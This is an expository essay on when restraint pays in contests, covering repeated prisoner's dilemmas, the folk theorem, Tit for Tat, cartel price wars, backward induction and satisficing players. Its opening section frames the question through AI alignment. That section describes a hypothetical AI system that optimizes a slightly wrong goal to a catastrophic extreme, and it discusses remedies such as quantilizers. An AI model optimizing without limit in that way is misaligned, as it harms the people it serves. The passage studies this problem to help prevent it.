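# Whether restraint pays in a contest: repeated games, nuclear deterrence and limited war

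## What it means for restraint to pay in a contest

Restraint in a contest means doing or demanding less than one could at that moment, whatever the reason. Scholars have studied it in three main settings. The theory of repeated games describes rivals who meet repeatedly and hold back because each expects the other to respond in the next round. The theory of nuclear deterrence explains why two states that could destroy each other leave their most powerful weapons unused. Scholars of limited war study why states at war spare certain weapons, targets or territory. In all three settings, a side that could have taken more took less and seems to have benefited. The question is where that gain comes from and how much of it depends on the rival's ability to retaliate.

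Some of the current interest in the question comes from AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems whose goals match those of the people they serve. Alignment researchers worry about a system that pushes a slightly wrong goal to its extreme. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a world with finitely many possible states, none of which people consider perfect. They prove that a system whose values differ from human values on a single state can still end up in the worst state if it optimizes without limit. In their railway example, the system scores three of four switch settings correctly but gives the top score to the one in which two trains collide. The natural remedy is to optimize less hard. The Alignment Forum's page *soft optimizer* gives the usual example of this "mild optimization", a system that is told to paint one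 car pink, does so and stops. A modest goal does not guarantee that behaviour, since a system whose goal is only one pink car can still use enormous resources to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Satisficing, which means accepting a good-enough outcome instead of searching for the best one, does not guarantee it either, because building a ruthless maximizer may itself be a good-enough plan.

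Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact design, the quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the system starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. Discarding the other nine tenths makes each remaining action at most ten times likelier than before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of drawing from all the ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of a heap of apples, one of them rotten. If the heap holds 1,000, a blind draw picks the rotten apple 0.1% of the time and a draw from the hundred best-looking picks it at most 1% of the time, but always taking the best-looking apple could mean taking the rotten one every time. The method sacrifices performance, and *An Approach to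 Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges the loss too great for it to be worth using. Taylor also found that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, partly because the factor of ten can apply again in every round. People disagree about whether hard tasks can be done mildly at all. In the discussion under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that a safe system could build a billion-dollar company in an industry full of competitors, because a system that can outwit competitors is close to being able to outwit people in general. Contests seem to be the worst case for a mild player, since a rival turns any slack into its own gain. Deterrence, limited war and repeated games seem to be counterexamples.

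### When one side's loss is the other's gain

How much a player loses by holding back depends on the contest. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who ride separate trains and must each choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice. Moriarty wins if they choose the same station, and otherwise Holmes wins.

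A best response is the strategy that serves a player best given what the others are doing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best response, so none gains by changing strategy alone. Theorists care about equilibria because, as the economist Roger Myerson points out in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), at least one player would act contrary to any other prediction if they believed it.

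With two stations, the equilibrium is for each man to toss a coin, and each then wins half the time. Now suppose that Holmes dislikes the second station and uses it only three times in ten. Moriarty's best response is to get off at the first station every time. Holmes's chance of escape then falls from 50% to 30%, and Moriarty's chance of catching him rises by the same twenty points. If Moriarty doesn't notice and keeps tossing his coin, Holmes still escapes half the time, so at best his restraint leaves his chances unchanged.

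Moriarty has no reason to reward Holmes for restraint, because only the chance of a capture matters in this game, and any reward would hurt Moriarty exactly as much as it helped Holmes. Threats would not work either, because Moriarty is already trying to do the worst he can to Holmes. Schelling therefore holds that threats and promises have no consequence in zero-sum games. A player who suspects that a deal would hurt him can fall back on the strategy with the best worst case, which here is to flip a coin.

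Some behaviour in a zero-sum game looks like restraint but isn't. A football team that stops attacking when it is three goals up gives up chances to score, but it may well be raising its odds of winning. If the team cares only about the result, it has given up nothing it values.

### When both sides can lose

Schelling regarded pure conflict of the Holmes kind as a special case, which in war would arise only in a fight to complete extermination. Most conflicts are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests conflict only in part and some outcomes are better or worse for both. A successful labour strike, for example, doesn't bankrupt the employer, and may never take place. For Schelling, winning means gaining by one's own values, which a player can do without beating anyone. This idea was less obvious then than it sounds now. In his 1980 preface, Schelling recalls that John Strachey,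 a Marxist economist who had been Britain's defence minister, told him he had thought of conflict and common interest as separate things that happened to coexist, until he read the book and understood that they could belong to a single structure.

Two small games show what players can gain by holding back. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each player either holds back ("cooperates") or goes as far as it can ("defects"), without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists the row player's payoff first.

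| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore the best response to either move, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point. Both would do better with mutual restraint, which gives each 3 points, but a player who holds back alone gets nothing. In a single round, neither player can make its restraint depend on the other's, but players who expect to meet again can. That possibility underlies both the folk theorem, a family of results about which outcomes repetition can sustain, and Tit for Tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

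Those 2 points are a gain only for players who value their own points. If each player cares only about its lead over the other, 3–3 and 1–1 are both worth zero, and 5–0 is worth five to one player and minus five to the other. The dilemma is then a zero-sum game in which restraint gains nothing, however many rounds they play. When people disagree about whether two rivals would benefit from restraint, it is often because they disagree about whether the rivals value their own points or only their lead.

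The game of chicken changes what happens when neither player holds back. Two drivers race toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve first.

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Go straight** | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

In this game, going straight is the best response only to a driver who swerves. Against one who goes straight, a driver loses 1 by swerving and 1,000 by going straight, so restraint pays even in a single round between drivers who feel no goodwill toward each other. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a third in which each goes straight with probability 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the risk of a crash exactly offsets the gain from going straight against a driver who swerves, and the drivers collide on average once in a million meetings.

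The driver who swerves avoids disaster but gives the other driver the prize, so each has a motive to look incapable of swerving, for instance by visibly disabling the steering wheel. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to this game. In those terms, mutual assured destruction, in which each side could still inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing the other's first attack, keeps the −1000 payoff in the table for both.

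The crash is the only reason to swerve, since the payoffs in each of the other three cells sum to zero. If each driver lost only 0.5 in a crash, going straight would be the better choice whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If one driver lost 0.5 and the other still lost 1,000, the first would go straight and the second would swerve every time.

### What a player holds back, and why

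Players in a contest can limit their aims, their means or their optimization. A shopkeeper who makes a living from one shop and doesn't want a second has limited aims. A union that goes on strike but leaves the emergency crews at work has limited means, though it may want a great deal. A tenant who takes the first flat that is large enough and cheap enough, with forty more on the list, has limited optimization, because he could have kept searching. Mild optimization in the alignment sense is a limit on the search, like the tenant's. Deterrence and limited war mostly supply examples of limits on aims and means. A general who may not bomb beyond a certain river can still search very hard for the best campaign on his side of it, so a limited war need not be a mildly optimized one.

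The reason behind the limit matters at least as much. Restraint is calculated when a player with unlimited aims holds back because the expected response would make going further worse for it. A built-in limit comes from the player's own goals, effort or reasoning, and it holds even when the player would gain something by going further. Suppose two hardware shops in a town both sell pumps at the usual price after a flood. One owner would happily charge triple but knows that his customers would hold it against him later. The other thinks that tripling the price would be wrong. Customers can't tell the owners' motives from their prices. But if both owners plan to sell up and leave at the end of the month, customers can no longer punish either of them, so the first owner triples his price and the second doesn't.

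Likewise, a driver's swerve doesn't show that his ambitions are modest, since someone who wanted the prize more than anything except survival would swerve too. A long record of restraint toward a rival who could respond is therefore weak evidence of how a player would treat a rival who couldn't. Built-in limits last even after the rival loses the power to respond, but a rival can exploit them, as Moriarty exploited Holmes's dislike of the second station. They also do the player more harm the closer the contest is to zero-sum.

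Economists use two laboratory games to separate generosity from calculation. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the responder must take whatever the proposer gives. *Preference and strategy in proposer’s prosocial giving in the ultimatum game* calls this "a game of pure preference", since the proposer has no rejection to guard against. In the earlier experiments reviewed in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, proposers offered about 40% of the sum in the ultimatum game and about 30% in the dictator game, and responders were likely to reject offers below 20%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about three quarters of the typical ultimatum offer is generosity and one quarter is calculation.

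That split is rough, since the averages pool different experiments and a dictator in a laboratory may still give because the experimenter is watching. But the gap itself is fairly well established. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games for real money and found significantly different outcomes, which doubling the stakes did not change. They concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. More than half of their dictators gave something, though considerably less on average than proposers offered when the other side could refuse. The rest gave nothing. Some proposers in the ultimatum game would presumably do the same as dictators, but they make respectable offers when the other side can refuse, so their offers alone don't identify them.

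## How the threat of later punishment sustains restraint

In the prisoner's dilemma both players move at the same time, so a player who suffers a defection can't respond until the next round, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game can immediately refuse a stingy offer. Whether restraint is worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how much the players value the next round. Game theorists write this weight as δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one round away counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away counts δ² times as much, and so on.

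The weight can come from the chance that the game continues or from impatience. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the example of two construction firms that bid for a city's contracts. After each contract there is a probability δ that another comes up, so the firms can expect 1/(1 − δ) contracts in all, or ten if δ is 0.9. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen 1992) combines both causes in one number. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round and the players discount the next round's payoffs at 5% interest, δ is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86. Either way, the players never reach a round they know is the last. In such a round nobody could punish a defection, and restraint would be much harder to explain.

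### Permanent retaliation

The simplest threat is to cooperate until someone defects and then to defect forever. Call the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. T is 5, for defecting against a cooperator; R is 3, for mutual cooperation; P is 1, for mutual defection; and S is 0, for cooperating against a defector. Against an opponent who makes this threat, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which adds up to

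3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 once. The opponent then defects in every later round, so the best the first player can do is to keep defecting and collect 1 per round, for a total of

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In general the condition is

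δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help. As long as both players have cooperated, the game ahead is the same in every round, so a player who wouldn't gain by defecting now wouldn't gain by doing it later.

The condition compares the one-time gain from defecting, 2 points, with the loss of 2 points in every later round. All the later rounds together count for δ/(1 − δ) rounds, which is 1 when δ is 1/2. So a player holds back if those rounds are worth at least one full round, which is a weak requirement. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gets the same threshold from somewhat different payoffs and notes that it corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per round.

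The threshold is harder to meet when defections take time to discover, because a round lasts as long as the other side needs to notice and respond. Suppose a one-year delay gives a δ of 0.9. If cheating on an agreement stays hidden for five years, the cheater collects the high payoff for all five, and the effective δ is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If it stays hidden for seven years, the effective δ is 0.48, which is too low for even permanent retaliation to deter cheating. The threshold also depends on how severe the punishment is. If mutual defection had a payoff of 2.9 instead of 1, δ would have to be at least 0.95.

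No harsher threat is available in this game, because a player can always get 1 per round by defecting. So below 1/2, nothing sustains cooperation in every round. The threat is also credible, because after a defection each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best response to that is to defect. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if, after any history, even one the strategies would never produce, each player would still want to follow its strategy.

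The drawback is that a single mistake ends cooperation for good. The players can soften the threat by agreeing to defect for a fixed number of rounds after any defection and then return to cooperation. For cooperation to hold, the 2 points gained by defecting must be no more than 2δ + 2δ² + …, with one term for each round of punishment. Two rounds of punishment suffice if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54.

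### Why Tit for Tat needs more patience

Tit for Tat forgives as soon as the defector cooperates again, and a patient rival has to be given no reason to abuse this. Consider a player who defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, defects in the third and so on. The opponent copies each move one round late, so the player collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperation is at least as good if

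3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²).

Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this reduces to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Tit for Tat must also deter a player who defects forever, which requires the same δ as permanent retaliation, here 1/2. These two conditions are enough because Tit for Tat responds only to the previous move, so a best reply to it can also depend only on the previous move. That leaves three courses to compare: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout and alternating.

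| Total payoff against Tit for Tat | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 2/3 | δ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Always cooperate** | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| **Always defect** | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| **Alternate, defecting first** | 6.7 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

At a δ of 0.6, then, permanent retaliation keeps a purely selfish player in line and Tit for Tat does not.

Rasmusen explains a second weakness of Tit for Tat. If both players use it and one defects once, retaliation makes them alternate forever in exploiting each other. The retaliator gets 5 first and 5/(1 − δ²) in total, whereas letting the defection pass would restore cooperation and bring it 3/(1 − δ). These are the same two sums as before, so whenever δ is above 2/3 and Tit for Tat strictly deters the first defection, a player who has just suffered one does better not to punish it. At exactly 2/3 that player loses nothing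 by punishing, but Tit for Tat fails after a round in which both players defected. It then prescribes defecting forever, which is worth 3 in total, whereas cooperating once would start the alternation and bring in 6. With these payoffs, Tit for Tat can therefore be an equilibrium but never a subgame perfect one.

### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that threats can sustain. The folk theorem describes the rest. Game theorists call it that because, as Rasmusen puts it, "its origins are hazy".

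The first is feasibility, which means that the players can produce a given pair of average payoffs by some mixture of outcomes over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the feasible pairs are those in the four-sided figure with corners (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5).

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. This is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 in the game of chicken, where a driver can always swerve. No equilibrium of a one-shot or repeated game can give a player a lower average payoff than this, because the player could do better by responding as well as it can in every round.

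The last condition is patience, meaning a δ close enough to 1. By the theorem, every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax payoff is then the average payoffs of some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

The theorem gives no reason for restraint in a zero-sum game such as the one between Holmes and Moriarty. Each man can guarantee himself a half chance of winning, so no outcome gives both men more than that, however often they meet.

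In the proof of the basic version, the players agree on a pattern of play that yields the desired payoffs. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. A patient player loses more from this punishment than it could gain by any single departure. But punishing may hurt the punishers too, and then nobody has a reason to believe they would carry out the threat.

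Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided this problem with a milder punishment. After any defection, the players return permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Each is then playing a best response, so the threat is credible, and it can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to that equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, this punishment is as severe as holding a player to the minmax payoff, because mutual defection pays exactly that amount.

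An example with two firms that sell the same product shows what Friedman's result leaves out. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls in a straight line as their total output rises. Suppose profits are scaled so that a monopolist would earn 36. If each firm responds as well as it can to the other's output, both earn 16, which is the Cournot equilibrium. If they restrict output together, they can earn 18 each. Friedman's threat sustains only agreements that give both firms more than 16. But the minmax payoff is 0, because either firm can flood the market until the price just covers costs. One firm might therefore bully the other into accepting 9 while it earns 18 itself. The threat of reverting to 16 each could not enforce that arrangement, because the victim would gain from the change.

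Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that with two players, every feasible payoff pair that gives each player more than their minmax payoff is the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium, provided the players are patient enough. With three or more players, they needed one more condition.

### Why punishers need a reason to punish

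Flooding the market to ruin a rival also ruins the firm that does it. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore required that punishing be in the punisher's own interest. The older solution was to threaten anyone who fails to punish with punishment, then anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on without end. This works if players don't discount the future at all. With discounting it can fail, because the threats may have to grow at every level and their severity is limited. When the discount factor δ is 0.9, all later rounds together count only nine times as much as the present one, so even an eternal punishment imposes a limited loss.

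Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is simpler. If either player departs from the agreed pattern, each keeps the other's payoff as low as it can for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the pattern. If either fails to do its part, the punishment starts again, so each carries it out to return to the agreed pattern as soon as possible.

In a game from their paper, with the moves renamed, two players each choose to work or to sabotage. If both work, each gets 1, and if both sabotage, each gets −1. If only one sabotages, the saboteur gets −2 and the other gets 0. Working is better whatever the other player does, so nobody needs a threat to make them work. Now suppose the players have settled on a custom in which a public lottery each round tells them both to work with probability 3/4 and both to sabotage with probability 1/4. Each then gets 0.5 on average. A player who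 works when the lottery calls for sabotage gets 0 instead of −1, a gain of 1. The players punish this with one round of mutual sabotage, which gives the offender −1 instead of an expected 0.5, a loss of 1.5 one round later. This threat deters the offense if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. The same condition applies to a player who refuses to sabotage during the punishment, who gains 1 but loses 1.5 in another round of punishment. The same threat therefore enforces both the custom and the punishment for breaking it.

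The custom is also pointless, since each player would get 1 if both ignored it. The threat of later punishment can sustain mutual harm as easily as it sustains restraint in the prisoner's dilemma.

With more than two players, a threat to punish may not be credible. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players each choose between two options, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they then get 0 too. Because all three always receive the same payoff, the group cannot reward the punishers or penalize only a player who refuses to punish. They show that players average at least 1/4 in every subgame perfect equilibrium, which is what they would get by tossing coins, although the minmax payoff is 0. To rule out such cases, they assume that the players' payoffs can vary independently.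 The group can then give each punisher a small reward once the punishment is over.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found that this assumes more than necessary. It is enough that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same way. An equilibrium only has to deter one player at a time, so the group needs, for each player, a way of continuing the game that this player likes less than the ones that follow anyone else's offence. Someone who shirks the punishment of another player then becomes the new offender and ends up worse off. If two players always want the same things, the group can't do this to either of them without doing it to the other. For example, two subsidiaries of one parent company won't willingly help bankrupt each other. The condition is close to the weakest possible,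 since Abreu and colleagues prove that it is also necessary in games where no two players can be pushed down to their lowest attainable payoffs at once.

A subgame perfect threat may still not be fully believable, because subgame perfection rules out changes of mind by one player but not by both together. Under permanent retaliation, a defection leaves both players with 1 per round forever when they could have 3. Either could propose returning to cooperation, and the other would gain by agreeing. If they expect to do that, the threat doesn't deter defection. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, conclude that in many games this prospect strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain. Being able to talk here weakens the punishment that rivals' restraint depends on, although it is usually thought to help them restrain themselves.

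### What the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem shows that restraint is possible among selfish players but gives no reason to expect it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting in every round remains an equilibrium at every value of δ, since a player who expects the other to defect forever has no better reply.

Many of the outcomes in between are lopsided, even when the players are identical. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma above with a δ of 0.9 and follow this pattern:

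- In odd rounds A defects and B cooperates, so A gets 5 and B gets 0.
- In even rounds both cooperate and get 3 each.
- If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever.

A averages about 4 per round and B about 1.5. B is most tempted to defect in an even round, when it could take 5 instead of 3. Keeping to the pattern from there is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or 15.8, while defecting is worth 5 now and 9 later, or 14. In an odd round, keeping to the pattern is worth 14.2 to B and defecting 10. B therefore keeps to the pattern, and A has even less reason to deviate. The pattern holds for any δ above about 0.84. If the players are more patient, the split can become more extreme, until A averages almost 4.33 and B barely more than 1. Nothing about the two players explains why A is ahead, since the arrangement would be equally stable if they swapped places.

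B does gain from restraint in this example, because it gets more than the 1 per round it would get from open conflict. But almost all the benefit goes to A. We can therefore infer little about whether the terms are good from the fact that a player gains by holding back.

When δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, players are too impatient for any threat to sustain steady cooperation, but they can still take turns exploiting each other. The player whose turn it is to lose gives up 1 point now and gains 4 extra points in the next round.

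Rasmusen's 1992 article points out that, under conditions much like those of the folk theorem, any sequence of moves over any finite number of rounds fits some subgame perfect equilibrium, even a sequence in which players do worse than their minmax payoff for a while. So neither fifty years of restraint nor fifty years of fighting can refute the claim that the parties are patient players in equilibrium. The useful predictions are comparative. Restraint should become harder to sustain when the parties care less about the future, when punishment hurts less, or when defections are harder to detect.

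### When defections are hard to see

The strategies so far assume that everyone sees every move. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) drops this assumption for a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but not what the others produce. The price also moves with demand, which the firms don't observe directly. A low price may therefore mean that another firm cheated or that demand fell.

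In their model the firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above the trigger, each firm keeps to its restricted output. When the price drops below it, all the firms return to the competitive Cournot output for a set period, whatever happens to the price, and then resume restraint. A firm that secretly produces more earns more immediately but raises the chance of a price war. The firms set the trigger and the length of the war so that, at the agreed output, each firm's gain from producing slightly more equals its expected loss from the higher risk of war.

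In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work this out, so when the price collapses they all know that weak demand caused it. They fight the price war anyway, because if they let such collapses pass, a firm could produce a little extra without risk and the restraint would break down. The punishment therefore falls only on innocent firms. With perfect observation, by contrast, the threat deters cheating and is never carried out.

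In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, weak demand alone has a 2.5% chance in each normal week of pushing the price below the trigger and starting a ten-week price war. High prices last forty weeks on average between wars, so the firms lose about a fifth of the gain from restraint. In general, firms do best to keep the price below the full monopoly level even between wars, because this reduces the temptation to cheat, and they then need fewer or shorter wars to deter it.

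These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the cartel that American railways ran in the 1880s to hold up freight rates. On Green and Porter's account, price wars helped hold the cartel together. The traditional reading was that such wars showed the cartel repeatedly breaking down, and some people concluded that governments need not intervene against such a fragile cartel. Green and Porter call the railway evidence "presumptive", which seems right. The pattern of prices fits their model, but they chose the industry because it suited the model's assumptions, and they concede that few industries would.

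The waste comes partly from not knowing whom to blame. In the model, one firm's extra output lowers the price exactly as much as another's, so the firms can only punish everyone. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show that the folk theorem survives imperfect observation if, for any two players, a deviation by one leaves a different statistical trace in the public evidence from a deviation by the other. The group can then punish the likely culprit and let the others benefit, so punishment need not destroy value for everybody. A treaty that lets inspectors trace a violation to a particular country is therefore worth more than one that reveals only that someone has cheated.

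### Strangers in large groups

In a large population, players may not know whom they are facing. Suppose each member of a crowd plays the prisoner's dilemma with a random stranger in every round, so nobody can take revenge on a particular defector. The economists Michihiro Kandori, in 1992, and Glenn Ellison, in 1994, showed that cooperation is still possible if everyone is rational. Each player who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, so a single defection spreads through the crowd until it comes back to the person who started it.

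Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, found that if some people defect no matter what, cooperation among anonymous players dies out as the group grows, however patient the others are. A rational player who secretly behaves like a habitual defector makes it look as if the group contained one more of them. If nobody knows exactly how many there are, 101 is about as likely as 100, and the group can't make its behaviour depend on the difference. Defecting therefore goes almost unpunished, and since it gives a higher payoff in each meeting, rational players end up defecting nearly all the time.

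With the payoffs used here, their bound implies that rational players in a very large crowd can cooperate in at most about 24% of rounds if there are 100 habitual defectors on average, and in at most about 2.4% if there are 10,000. The result depends on players not knowing exactly how many habitual defectors there are. If they knew, one more defector would stand out, and the argument would fail.

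Players who recognise each other are in a better position. As Sugaya and Wolitzky note, each can treat every acquaintance as a separate repeated game and retaliate only against those who have defected on it, so habitual defectors don't disrupt cooperation between other players. But in a group of 101, a player meets a given partner only once in a hundred rounds on average. Defecting on that partner still gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later meeting, so the discounted future meetings must again add up to at least one full round, which now requires a δ of about 0.99.

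## Players who settle for good enough, and games with a known end

Permanent retaliation and Tit for Tat both need a next round in which to punish. Suppose two players know from the start that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 200 times, the length of a match in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament. Nobody can punish a defection in round 200, so both players defect then, whatever happened earlier. Both foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round 199 will affect round 200, and they defect in round 199 too. The same reasoning applies to round 198, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two perfect optimizers, each knowing that the other is one, therefore earn 200 points each, although steady cooperation would earn them 600 each. Greater patience doesn't help them. Uncertainty about when the game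 will end doesn't help either if they know a date by which it must be over, because, as Rasmusen points out, the longest time left still shrinks to zero.

The economist Reinhard Selten found in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) that a known end also undermines threats. In his game, a chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a shop. The store earns 5 in a town where the rival stays out, 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it starts a price war. The rival earns 1 by staying out, 2 in a shared market and 0 in a price war. A sensible owner might fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest. Even if that took eleven price wars, the store would earn 45 in the other nine towns, against 40 from sharing all twenty. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the store shares. A price war in the nineteenth town can't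 change that, so the store shares there too. By backward induction, all twenty rivals enter and the store never fights.

Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game theory, and he thought explaining how people behave would require a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, objected instead to the assumption that players all expect each other to play the equilibrium. He wanted each player to assign its own probabilities to rivals' later moves and then choose the best course, as in a decision with no opponent.

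A known end matters because the players then have nothing left to threaten each other with. Suppose that after round 200 the two players divide a pot. Each names a split, and they get that split if they name the same one and nothing if they don't. Any split is then an equilibrium, so they can plan to share equally if both have cooperated and to give a lone defector nothing. A pot of 4 points is enough to sustain cooperation in all 200 rounds, because a player who defects in the last round gains 2 points but loses its 2-point half of the pot. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, treat the various escapes from backward induction as ways of creating such a threat in the closing stage. Players who don't optimize perfectly can create the threat without a pot.

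### Coming close to the best payoff

In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), the economist Roy Radner slightly relaxed the assumption that firms optimize perfectly. He studied firms that are satisfied with getting close to their best response. A set of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if no player could raise its average payoff per round by more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

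Suppose both players in the 200-round game use permanent retaliation and so earn 600 points each. A player who defects in round 199 gets 5 points and then 1, the same total as cooperating in both rounds. Defecting any earlier loses points. A player gains only by cooperating until round 200 and then defecting, which earns 5 points instead of 3. That gain of 2 points averages 0.01 a round. If both players overlook gains that small, they can cooperate to the end.

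Players may not overlook the gain from deviating when the time comes. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, therefore study a stricter test, which measures the gain from the moment when a player would deviate. If a player averages a 2-point gain over the remaining rounds, the tolerance needed to overlook it rises as the end approaches.

| Rounds left, counting the current one | 200 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
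| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gain per remaining round** | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 |

Players who reassess in every round and tolerate a loss of 0.1 can cooperate as long as at least 20 rounds are left. If they do, they defect only in the last 19 rounds and earn 562 points each. They would also defect only in the last 19 rounds of a 2,000-round game, so the closing stage matters less in a longer game.

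Radner found that if an industry's life is long relative to the number of firms, there are equilibria in which a cartel lasts for any given time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's life, every equilibrium is close to the competitive one. The two-firm market from the previous section suggests why. In that market, a firm that breaks a cartel of two gains 2.25 in that round, and a firm that breaks a cartel of ten gains 7.29. The industry must last longer for the larger gain to look negligible.

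It is debatable whether such players are nearly rational. Benoît and Krishna point out that a small average loss can add up to a large total. A tolerance of 0.01 points a round would let a player ignore a loss of 10,000 points in a game of a million rounds. They also consider a cap on the total loss, but this can allow a large loss in a single round. Two points out of 600 are trivial, but in the last round they are two of the five points available.

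This objection is much weaker when players can adjust their moves finely. Benoît and Krishna report a theorem by Chou and Geanakoplos that in such games any positive tolerance for a total loss is enough to sustain cooperation, provided that the one-round equilibrium leaves room for both players to gain. In the two-firm market, each firm earns 16 a round in the Cournot equilibrium and 18 in a full cartel. A firm's profit hardly changes with its own output near its best response, so a small joint cut in output raises both profits noticeably while leaving each firm little to gain by cheating. If each firm will overlook a gain of 0.01 in the last round only, they can sustain a joint cut that raises each firm's profit in that round to 16.26. Each firm then has 0.26 to lose by cheating in the round before, which is enough to enforce a larger cut there and raise each firm's profit to 17.12. The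 round before that can yield 17.91 each, and the firms can keep the full cartel profit of 18 in all earlier rounds.

### When only one player settles

Suppose that one player uses permanent retaliation to the end and the other is a perfect optimizer who knows this. The optimizer cooperates for 199 rounds and defects in the last, earning 602 points to the satisficer's 597. This exploitation leaves the satisficer only 3 points worse off than if both had cooperated throughout. If both had been known to be optimizers, each would have earned 200.

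A satisficer has to be somewhat more tolerant when it faces an optimizer than when it faces another satisficer. If it foresees the betrayal in round 200, it could earn 600 by defecting in round 199, so cooperating in that round gives up 3 points, or 0.015 a round over the whole game. A player who would overlook 0.01 but not 0.015 would defect first. The optimizer would then want to defect a round earlier, and cooperation would start to unravel. Rasmusen describes a similar bargain in which one player commits to retaliation and the other then chooses its strategy. The second player defects in the last round, and the first accepts this because any plan to defect earlier would make the second defect earlier too.

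The satisficer loses little under this arrangement because it passes up small gains of its own but does not ignore the other player's defections. If it also tolerated defections that lowered its average payoff by no more than 0.1 a round, an optimizer could betray it six times in 200 rounds without provoking it. The optimizer must also believe that the satisficer will hold back. An optimizer who mistook it for another optimizer would defect from the first round, and the satisficer would earn 199, one point less than by always defecting.

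### A small doubt about the other player

The optimizer doesn't have to be sure what kind of opponent it faces. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers two players, A and B, in a game of known length. B thinks there is a small probability p that A can only play Tit for Tat, but A is in fact selfish.

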